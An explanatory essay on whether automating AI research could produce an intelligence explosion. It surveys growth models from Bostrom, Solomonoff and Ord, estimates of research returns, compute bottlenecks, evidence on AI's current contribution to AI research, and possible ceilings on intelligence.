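The best-known model with an infinity in it comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In this model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by its recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant and the AI supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence I, growth is only exponential.

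Bostrom then considers a system that people have been improving with constant effort and that has doubled in capacity every 18 months. For constant effort to produce steady doubling, recalcitrance must have been falling in inverse proportion to I. He supposes that it goes on falling in this way after the AI begins to contribute. If we measure I in units of the human effort, so that I = 1 at the moment when the AI contributes as much as all the people together, the equation is

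dI/dt = c(1 + I)I, with c = ln 2/18 ≈ 0.0385 per month.

The 1 in the brackets is the human effort and the I beside it is the AI's. The last I comes from the falling recalcitrance. Starting from I = 1 at month 0, the solution is

I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18).

Intelligence, I, doubles to 2 at t = 7.5 months, when both sides equal two thirds. The left side is below 1 for any finite I, but the right side reaches 1 at month 18, so intelligence is infinite by then. In those 18 months, people working without the AI's help would have doubled it once.

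Nearly all of the growth comes at the end. Intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level about eight days before the end of month 18, a thousand times about 19 hours before, and a million times a little over a minute before. It therefore doubles about ten times between the thousandfold and millionfold points, then infinitely many times in the remaining minute or so. The equation has no term for the time a redesign would take.

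The explosive growth depends mostly on falling recalcitrance, and Thorstad objects that Bostrom bases this fall on a misreading of the history of computer chips. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 rather than staying constant.

This weakens the model less than one might expect, because recalcitrance is the effort per unit, and the later doublings contain far more units than the early ones. At one doubling every two years, chips would have improved about three-millionfold over that period, so the effort per unit would still have fallen by a factor of about 165,000. Correcting for this lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8 for large I. Thorstad's other objection, that transistor counts aren't intelligence, is harder to answer. Treating them as intelligence implies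 that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

Almost three decades before Bostrom, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, derived infinite growth from the falling price of computing. Computer scientists were halving that price about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more artificial researchers, who would bring the price down even faster.

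Ord reduces the idea to a series in which each doubling of computing speed also doubles the researchers' speed. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, the whole series again takes 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

Solomonoff's own equations take longer to reach infinity because they include spending on machines. Once the research community is large, it grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, so p is 2. If people spend enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the equations reach infinity in between four and five years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21. Spending less delays infinity but can't prevent it, because p is still 2.

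Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He concluded from the 11-year version only that the scientific community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

### Faster than exponential without an infinity

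In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, everything that grows faster than an exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces kA^p with any function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A), and asks when the climb to infinity takes a finite time. At level A, a small step upwards of size dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps from the starting level gives

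t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If the total is finite and f(A) stays above zero as A grows, there is a singularity at t*; growth would stop if f(A) reached zero. Ord calls this pair of requirements the blow-up condition, and Jafari and colleagues use it under its classical name, Osgood's criterion.

Growth is faster than exponential whenever f(A)/A rises without limit. The blow-up condition is slightly stricter, and f(A) = A log A meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose A starts at 10 and dA/dt = kA log A, with k chosen so that the logarithm of A doubles every year. A is then 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it remains finite at every date.

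Ord suggests that a process might follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the word "singularity", preferred this equation because it avoids an infinity. But the range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 brings the infinity back, and a little duplicated effort could push the process below A log A. Ord says that by itself the case would be little more than a curiosity.

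### The time it takes to go round the loop

A differential equation treats feedback as continuous, as though each improvement immediately contributed to the next. In practice, improvements come in rounds, because someone has to design a better chip or training method, build it and put it to use before it can help with the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

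If every round takes a year, any finite period contains only finitely many rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so A is always finite. With f(A) = A², continuous feedback would make A infinite in a finite time, but yearly rounds produce only the kind of growth that A log A gave. The same is true of shorter rounds, as long as they never become shorter than some minimum, such as a day.

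A singularity therefore takes infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's theorem states two conditions, which are together necessary and sufficient:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … does;
- the gains in A add up without limit.

The first condition is harder to meet, because the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to be finite. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total is infinite, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite. The gains don't need to increase from round to round. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, and so is adding 1/n in the nth round.

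Ord compares two extreme processes. Both start at A = 1, with a first round of one year. In the first process, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A has 620 digits after four rounds, which take 25 months, but the process never reaches a singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches a singularity after about a hundred years, but A is still only about 226 after 90 years. The process without a singularity would be far more dramatic to live through.

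A less extreme case shows the effect of a minimum generation time. Suppose that each generation of AI systems is twice as capable as the last, and that the generation time starts at 12 months and halves every time. Without a minimum, the generation times (12 + 6 + 3 + …) add up to 24 months, so capability becomes infinite at month 24. If no generation can take less than one month, the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and the fifth takes one month. The fifth ends at month 23.5, so capability at month 24 is 32 times its starting level.

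| Shortest possible generation time | Gain by month 24 | Gain by month 48 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | – |
| 1 month | 32-fold | 537-million-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 6 months | 8-fold | 128-fold |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 16-fold |

Any minimum removes the infinity, but the speed of the process then depends heavily on the size of that minimum. Without a figure, we can't tell whether two years of feedback would be followed by steady improvement or a doubling every month.

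With the same gain per round, growth can be much faster when rounds are shorter. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of the first artificial nuclear reactor. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team brought a pile of uranium and graphite to the point where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. At that rate, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,150 rounds. A small share of the neutrons came out after a delay, so doubling took two minutes, which was slow enough for Fermi to shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. If the neutrons released without delay (prompt neutrons) had given the same factor on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

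Yudkowsky borrows the term "prompt critical" from nuclear physics, though he stresses that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he isn't arguing by analogy. An AI would be prompt critical if it could reinvest its gains at once by rewriting its software or acquiring more existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. He suggests that by the time these quick improvements ran out, the AI might be clever enough to find fast ways of making better hardware.

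Ord doubts that the quick improvements would improve AI very much. The feedback loops that improve AI vary enormously in length. Finding a successor to today's method of printing chips could take decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and an AI can rewrite its scaffold, the program that feeds the model instructions and tools, in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A model that keeps redesigning its scaffold without changing itself will probably run out of useful changes soon. Each of the slower loops seems likely to have a minimum duration.

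I think Ord is right about the infinity, which requires rounds shorter than a second, and then shorter than a billionth of a second. But he has not refuted Yudkowsky's scenario, which doesn't require an infinity. A limited number of quick rounds would be enough if they made the AI capable enough to shorten the slow ones. Whether they would depends on the particular technologies, and we can't determine it from a growth equation.

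### Where the curve ends

In Ord's own picture of an explosion, capability first grows exponentially, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential for a while. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, the gains shrink as capability nears a ceiling, and capability levels off. He lists various possible ceilings, some far below the limits of intelligence.

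The minimum generation time ends the second phase but has little effect on the height of the plateau. In the case with a one-month minimum, capability doubles every month from month 23.5 onwards. If nothing slowed growth along the way, capability would reach a ceiling of a million times its starting level by about month 38, and a ceiling of a billion times that level ten months later. An argument against a singularity therefore does not count against the near-limit claim.

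A singularity in the model does not support that claim either. The model reaches infinity because the equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves out whatever would stop the real process. With nothing to halt growth, A eventually passes every finite level for any value of p, even one far below 1, though it takes longer when returns are poor.

Modellers who want growth to stop have to build in a limit themselves. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the software level would otherwise go to infinity whenever r is above 1, so they choose a ceiling and lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero there. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows for the rest. The ceiling is an assumption of the model rather than a result, and they admit that setting its height involved a fair amount of guesswork.

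It may be impossible to tell from the early part of a growth curve where its ceiling is. For example, a process with p = 2 might start at A = 1 and be on course to reach infinity at month 18. Multiplying its growth rate by 1 − A/K makes growth stop at a ceiling K instead. At month 12, A is 2.99 if K is a thousand and 3.00 if K is a billion. An observer would have to measure capability to within a third of one per cent to tell the two apart, and no existing measure of AI capability is nearly that precise. The two processes get halfway to their ceilings within three days of each other, though one ceiling is a million times higher than the other.

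World population has already grown in a similar way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing as it had. Thorstad, who uses the case as a warning, notes that world population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, but that the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. The model fitted past growth well, but its prediction of an infinite population gave no indication of the level at which growth would stop.

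Jafari and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement. They propose that AI companies plot the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability. The slope is p, and a slope above 1 would be a warning of a runaway process. This seems sensible as a warning about the near future, but their theorem about infinity requires growth to stay above kA^p at every level of capability, and a company can measure the slope only at levels its systems have already reached.

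Ord shows that more careful measurement can't close this gap. Whether there is a singularity depends on how f(A) behaves as A increases without limit, so slow growth over any finite range can be offset by faster growth later, and fast growth may not last. Suppose some measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every t even though the first three months look like the approach to a singularity.

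Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also want figures on how p is changing and how far the generation time can fall. Such figures could justify a forecast for the next few doublings. A forecast of where the process stops also needs a reason to believe that the returns will persist at levels of capability nobody has observed.

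## Whether improvements keep paying for further improvements

No machine yet surpasses people at everything, so nobody has observed what returns such machines would get from trying to improve machines. Estimates have to rely on the evolution of the human brain, industries that have spent decades improving one product, and AI research so far. Each case covers a limited range of capability, and much of the disagreement is about whether its results hold beyond that range.

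### The evolution of the human brain

In the 2013 paper that uses Fermi's reactor as an example, Yudkowsky also sets out a case against an explosion. On most interesting problems in computer science, equal steps in performance seem to take exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts work w into improving itself would then gain only about log(w), and reinvesting the gain would add very little. If w is 1,000, the first gain is 6.908, using natural logarithms. Reinvesting that raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds add less than a hundred-thousandth. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle", in which engineers might build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but millions of such machines would accomplish only slightly more than one.

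The opposing argument is that the evolution of the human brain did not show such steeply diminishing returns. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus*, whose brain was about a third the size of ours, to *Homo erectus*. The two intervals were roughly equal, since *Australopithecus* appeared about four million years ago, *Homo erectus* about two million and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that this version is "incredibly oversimplified", though he says a fuller analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

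Agriculture, science and computers made humanity far more productive, but nobody could use those gains to grow a larger brain or run their neurons faster. Proponents of the intelligence explosion argue that an AI could do the equivalent, so its growth should be much faster than any in human history.

The evolutionary record is evidence against improvement fizzling out below the human level. Natural selection does not get better at designing brains as the brains improve, so it kept up this pace without any feedback. But the record stops at the human brain, and returns could become poor just above it. The record is also subject to a selection effect, which Yudkowsky covers in a section of his paper. Only a species whose evolution got this far can study the record, so we would see a successful run even if such runs were very rare.

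We also can't use the record to estimate the returns ratio r, the number of doublings in capability per doubling of cumulative research effort, because the result depends on when we start counting effort. Suppose we treat each year of evolution as the same amount of effort and use brain size as a crude measure of capability. If we start when our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about seven million years ago, cumulative effort rose about 2.3-fold between the first *Australopithecus* and today while the brain tripled, so r is about 1.3. If we start with the first brains, more than 500 million years ago, cumulative effort rose by less than 1% over the same period, so r is above 100. Brain size is also a doubtful measure of capability, because much of what humans have achieved depends on accumulated culture as well as on better brains. People with brains like ours spent most of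 the last 300,000 years as hunter-gatherers.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad demands much stronger evidence than this. The explosion he attacks would have to continue until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice, which he considers an extraordinary claim. In his view, advocates cannot support it by showing that such growth is physically possible or that our evidence doesn't rule it out. He thinks we should give the claim very low credence until they offer many excellent reasons to believe it.

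This is a reasonable standard for the claim he has in mind, and even more so for the near-limit claim, which requires progress to continue for longer. It has less force against the prediction that AI progress would speed up for a few doublings after AI took over the research. Anyone confident this won't happen must think returns are already poor at that level, and they need evidence for that too.

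Most of Thorstad's own evidence is about research productivity, the output researchers get from a given amount of effort. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the time between catches grows. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields per acre dropped by 15%. For computer chips, he cites the finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the research effort needed for each doubling has risen eighteenfold, which he also uses against Bostrom.

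Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because easy discoveries are scarce no matter who looks for them. He makes one exception for the difficulty of mastering an ever larger stock of knowledge, which machines handle much better than people.

His figures describe research by people, and better crops or chips do not by themselves produce more researchers. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement also enlarges the workforce, so the question is whether the available effort grows faster than the effort needed. Between 1971 and 2014, the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, so the effort needed for a doubling rose by about 15% from one doubling to the next. A workforce that doubled each time would easily keep up. An eighteenfold rise is slightly more than four doublings, so r, the number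 of chip doublings per doubling of effort, is about 5.

Other estimates for hardware agree. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, report that r has historically been about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that these estimates may be too high, because chips also became cheaper as workers gained experience and factories grew, but even half of 5 would be well above 1. If we ignore duplicated effort, an r of 5 gives a growth exponent p of 0.8 with a fixed number of human researchers and 1.8 if the improving product does the research. Thorstad is right that ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but this is compatible with accelerating feedback.

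The calculation assumes that twice as many transistors could do twice as much research. Thorstad cites evidence against that from Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, the use of computing power had grown exponentially, while performance had improved only linearly.

How bad this is depends on how performance is measured. Chess and Go players usually have Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore improves its odds exponentially against any fixed opponent. Neither number measures how much better the program would be at research. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. They have mostly avoided the problem by instead measuring efficiency, meaning how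 much research the same chips can do.

### Parts that do not improve

A process may also slow down because one part of it fails to improve. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine tenths of an algorithm can run faster but the remaining tenth cannot. The whole algorithm can then become at most ten times faster. Search methods may be a real example of a part that can barely improve, since mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on them for so long that the methods may be close to the best possible performance. Building power stations, mines and factories also takes time, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of it thousands of times more efficient overnight.

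In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show how this can make a feedback loop stall. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Each improvement to that process makes better AI, which finds the next improvement sooner, so progress can accelerate for a time. But the total compute required can never fall below half the starting amount, and progress stalls as it nears that limit. They call this a "growth spurt" and consider such spurts likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than with others. It should help most where checking results takes little compute, for example in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where each test takes a lot.

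A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. For example, the programs that carry out a model's basic operations on a chip might use 50% of the chip's capacity, so better programs could at most double that. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands or more.

Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. This seems too strong if an explosion means a rapid rise, since a tenfold gain within a few months would qualify even if a bottleneck then stopped progress, and AI might later learn to improve the slow part as well. The point is a stronger objection to the claim that AI would get close to the highest possible level, since that requires overcoming every bottleneck on the way.

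### Estimates of r for AI software

Eth and Davidson wanted to know what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed, so they looked for figures on how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown. Most of the figures come from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
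| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Epoch measured how much the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard fell over the decade to 2022. For research effort, it counted the authors who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The estimate ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, so the data fit both a slowdown and a rapid acceleration. An author count is a crude measure, because the average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew. Epoch also estimated only the efficiency of training systems, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on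 the efficiency of running them.

The estimate for algorithms in general is even rougher. The median class of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Eth and Davidson divide the first rate by the second and advise readers to be especially skeptical of the result.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what efficiency figures leave out. Companies improve models after training, for example by giving them tools and better instructions, which might raise r by a factor of up to two. New abilities might raise it by a similar factor. With these adjustments, their best guess for r is 1 to 4. Because all the data come from years in which computing power was growing, they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of chips. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements,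 and each is big enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if the number of chips stays fixed and people do not intervene, though they hesitated to give a figure.

Progress would slow gradually if r were below 1. If r is 0.7 and software first doubles in a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the fifth takes less than five days. Both results depend on the assumption that ten researchers working for a month achieve as much as one working for ten months. Allowing for duplicated work would bring both cases closer to steady exponential growth.

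How far a rapid rise could go depends on how much software can improve. Eth and Davidson compare AI training with human learning. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a person uses roughly 10^24 operations to reach productive adulthood, which takes about thirty years. The largest AI systems in 2025 took close to 10^26 operations to train. Training would have to become about a hundred times more efficient to match human learning, and the first systems able to automate AI research will probably take far more than 10^26 operations to train.

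Davidson and Houlden needed a ceiling for their model, so one of them interviewed people about how, and by how much, efficiency could improve beyond the brain's level, and had others review the results. In a later online discussion, he accepted that the true uncertainty is "way bigger" than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also allow for lower ceilings.

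### Computing power for experiments

The estimates of r may attribute progress to researchers that actually came from extra chips. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and the computing power for these experiments grew along with the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of models. The rest went into experiments and other training whose results did not go directly into a product. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

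Much depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. If companies readily switch to whichever becomes cheaper, the two are good substitutes, and cheap AI labour could make up for a shortage of experiments. If companies keep buying them in nearly the same proportions, a shortage of either limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest companies could settle the question by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive.

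Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of chips. They could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, end it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from each result. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But this doesn't help if experiments have to grow with the best models to stay useful. If the best system were as far beyond today's models as today's models are beyond GPT-3, researchers might learn very little from testing a model the size of GPT-3.

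Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the efficiency of pretraining, the longest phase of training, rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements seem to help only when models are trained with a great deal of computing power.

To show how much this could matter, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithmic quality A and training compute T as follows:

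C = min(A, T) × T.

If T is 100 and A is 50, C is 5,000. Doubling A doubles C to 10,000. After that, even a thousandfold improvement in the algorithms adds nothing until somebody builds more computers. This example isn't a claim about how AI works. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because computing power was growing, which made those algorithms profitable to find. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for different algorithms and find them.

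The most powerful models can also take months to train, which would delay each new generation. Eth and Davidson answer that AI researchers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. The tenth run would take less than five days. Ord's argument about minimum generation times implies that runs can't keep getting shorter for ever, but even ten such runs might bring a very large improvement. Davidson estimates that the need for training would make the transition from automated research to strongly superhuman AI take up to three times as long.

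### Feedback between research fields

Holding the number of chips fixed simplifies the calculation, but companies would keep buying chips, and AI would help design them. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) study such cases in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* Cunningham and colleagues apply Davidson and colleagues' method to a model in which better AI raises output, which pays for more data and computing power.

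This method uses a table showing, for each pair of quantities, what percentage faster one grows when the other rises by 1%. A single number calculated from the table, its dominant eigenvalue, measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops. If it is above 1, progress accelerates without any further increase in outside effort.

Two fields can accelerate together even when neither could alone. Suppose the pace of software progress is proportional to S^0.6 × H^0.5, where S is the level of software and H the level of hardware, and the pace of hardware progress is proportional to H^0.6 × S^0.5. If only one field improves, its growth exponent is 0.6 and its percentage growth rate falls. When both rise together, the exponents add up to 1.1 and both growth rates increase.

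An estimate of r for software alone can therefore understate the chance that progress will accelerate. But the loops through hardware and the wider economy are slower, because they depend on sales, construction and investment. Funding for them may also run short, since spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Cunningham and colleagues' evidence against acceleration includes a forthcoming argument by Halperin that companies might "run out of GDP".

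### How much AI now contributes to AI research

Instead of extrapolating from human researchers, we can ask how much today's models speed up the work on their successors. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort;
- the percentage gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability;
- the number of points of capability gained from 1% more algorithmic efficiency.

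If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates by itself. The calculation measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It uses 1 for the first quantity, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, because both have roughly tripled each year. It uses 0.065 for the last, the number of points gained from 1% more computing power, based on the relation between computing power and index scores. With these values, the product reaches 1 if each point of capability adds about 15% to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the product to reach 1, replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

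The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's own staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, an improvement of 1% would lead to a further improvement of less than 0.6%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, though they call the calculation very rough and think the figure has been rising.

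Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. Anson Ho has estimated that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that change alone, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the average of 9%. But if research effort is now growing fivefold a year, because companies run so many AI systems in their research, the threshold rises above 20%. The 9% average may also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight was worth about 19%, which is above the original threshold.

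The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from a survey of people at the company that sells the model, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point, too little even for the lower threshold. When METR researchers measured the effect on experienced programmers in 2025, they found that AI made them slower.

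Faster work by engineers also need not speed up AI progress by the same amount. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the potential gain from the part that remains after the whole development process.

The laboratories have published other figures about themselves, all of which show increases. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. The company's 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal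 coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Lines of code measure activity, and AI may write longer programs. OpenAI's figure measures an input, and since the share grew a hundredfold, it must have started at 1% or less. The comparison of research decisions is the most relevant evidence, but a better decision helps only as much as the experiment it leads to. In the companies' own tests, the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging.

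Forecasts also vary. In August 2025, METR published a survey on whether effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could build its successor unaided and make progress no faster than people do.

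### Why an r above 1 is not enough

If better data showed that r for AI software was 1.4 today, even with a fixed number of chips, we would have good reason to expect acceleration once AI took over the research. With a first doubling of one month and a constant r, each doubling would take about 18% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take less than six months in total. If r were constant at 0.7 instead, the forty doublings needed for a trillionfold improvement would take about 35,000 years. Anyone who thinks that software research alone will bring machines close to the limit within a human lifetime therefore almost has to assume that r will be above 1 for much of the way.

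But r will not stay constant. Eth and Davidson point out that it must reach zero once software is as efficient as the hardware allows, because more research then brings no gain, and that it may fall well before then for other reasons. Today's value doesn't indicate how quickly it will fall. If r starts at 1.4 and loses 0.1 with each doubling of software efficiency, it drops to 1 after four doublings, a 16-fold gain. If it loses 0.01 with each doubling, it takes forty doublings to drop to 1, a gain of about a trillionfold. After the first doubling, r is 1.30 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. The best available estimate for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so no present method could distinguish the two cases at that point.

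In the first case, r reaches zero after 14 doublings, and software research ends at about 16,000 times the original efficiency. This is close to the highest possible level if r fell because no better software exists for those chips. But r might also have fallen because experiments became too expensive or because one part of the process never improved, in which case much better software would exist that the machines could not find. Both explanations would produce the same values of r throughout the decline.

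All these estimates also concern only software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The loop can accelerate even if only the narrow ones improve. They expect this to happen first in software, games and mathematics, where a machine can check its own results. An AI might become extremely good at making AI training more efficient while improving only slowly at tasks whose results take years to appear. They allow that progress could spread to broad capabilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from far less data, but r can be above 1 without this.

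## How high the ceiling on intelligence could be

Progress in AI software must end somewhere, because a given set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, and one of them must be the best for any particular job. People disagree greatly about how far above human beings that limit lies. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has asked why we couldn't already be at the maximum, or just below it. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog essay replying to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, approaches the question through the biology of the brain.

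### Why the human brain is unlikely to be the maximum

Human brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The adult brain runs on about 20 watts and must get rid of the heat. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about one two-millionth of the speed of light, so signals would take longer to travel between parts of a much larger brain. Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but the essay reports, as Good suggested, that neurons in the human cortex are already close to the size at which random chemical events would make them misfire.

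Energy, heat and delay also limit machines, but the limits are not the same as for brains. A data centre can use as much electricity as a town, and unlike a human brain, it doesn't have to be small enough for childbirth.

Evolution also selected brains for reproduction rather than science. Our ancestors lived in groups, where a likeable person could often rely on the intelligence of others. The essay argues that an artificial system could give up many of the brain's biological and social skills in exchange for better reasoning.

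Kelly and Hoel think a mind can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another, and that humans have already struck a good balance. The essay replies that people who are better at one kind of mental task tend to be better at others. This correlation is some evidence against steep trade-offs, but it covers only the human range and may partly reflect that some brains are healthier than others.

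In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter finds no good argument that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, even for biological beings. He doubts that we are already close to the best possible at achieving our goals, though he cannot rule it out. His view seems about right, because the limits on brains are mostly accidents of animal biology, and it would be a strange coincidence if they matched the limits on thought.

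### Six possible ceilings

Ord lists six levels at which an intelligence explosion might stop:

- the limits of intelligence itself, which apply even to a perfect reasoner;
- the most intelligence that the available matter and energy can support;
- the best that one kind of hardware can do, such as silicon chips;
- the best that one kind of algorithm can do, such as neural networks;
- the most that a system can learn from the data it has;
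- an earlier stall, caused by some weakness in the AI that starts the process.

Ord complains that people sometimes tacitly assume that only the limits of intelligence itself would stop an intelligence explosion, and then treat the resulting machine as omniscient or perfectly rational. The explosion would stop at whichever limit is lowest, unless the machines found a way to raise that limit, for example by collecting more data or replacing silicon with something better.

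### Perfect play and unanswerable questions

In some tasks the limit of intelligence is easy to see. Hutter imagines a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, where a child can learn a perfect strategy and no superintelligence could do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to its end, but this takes far too much computation. Chess players can therefore keep improving without reaching the limit. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

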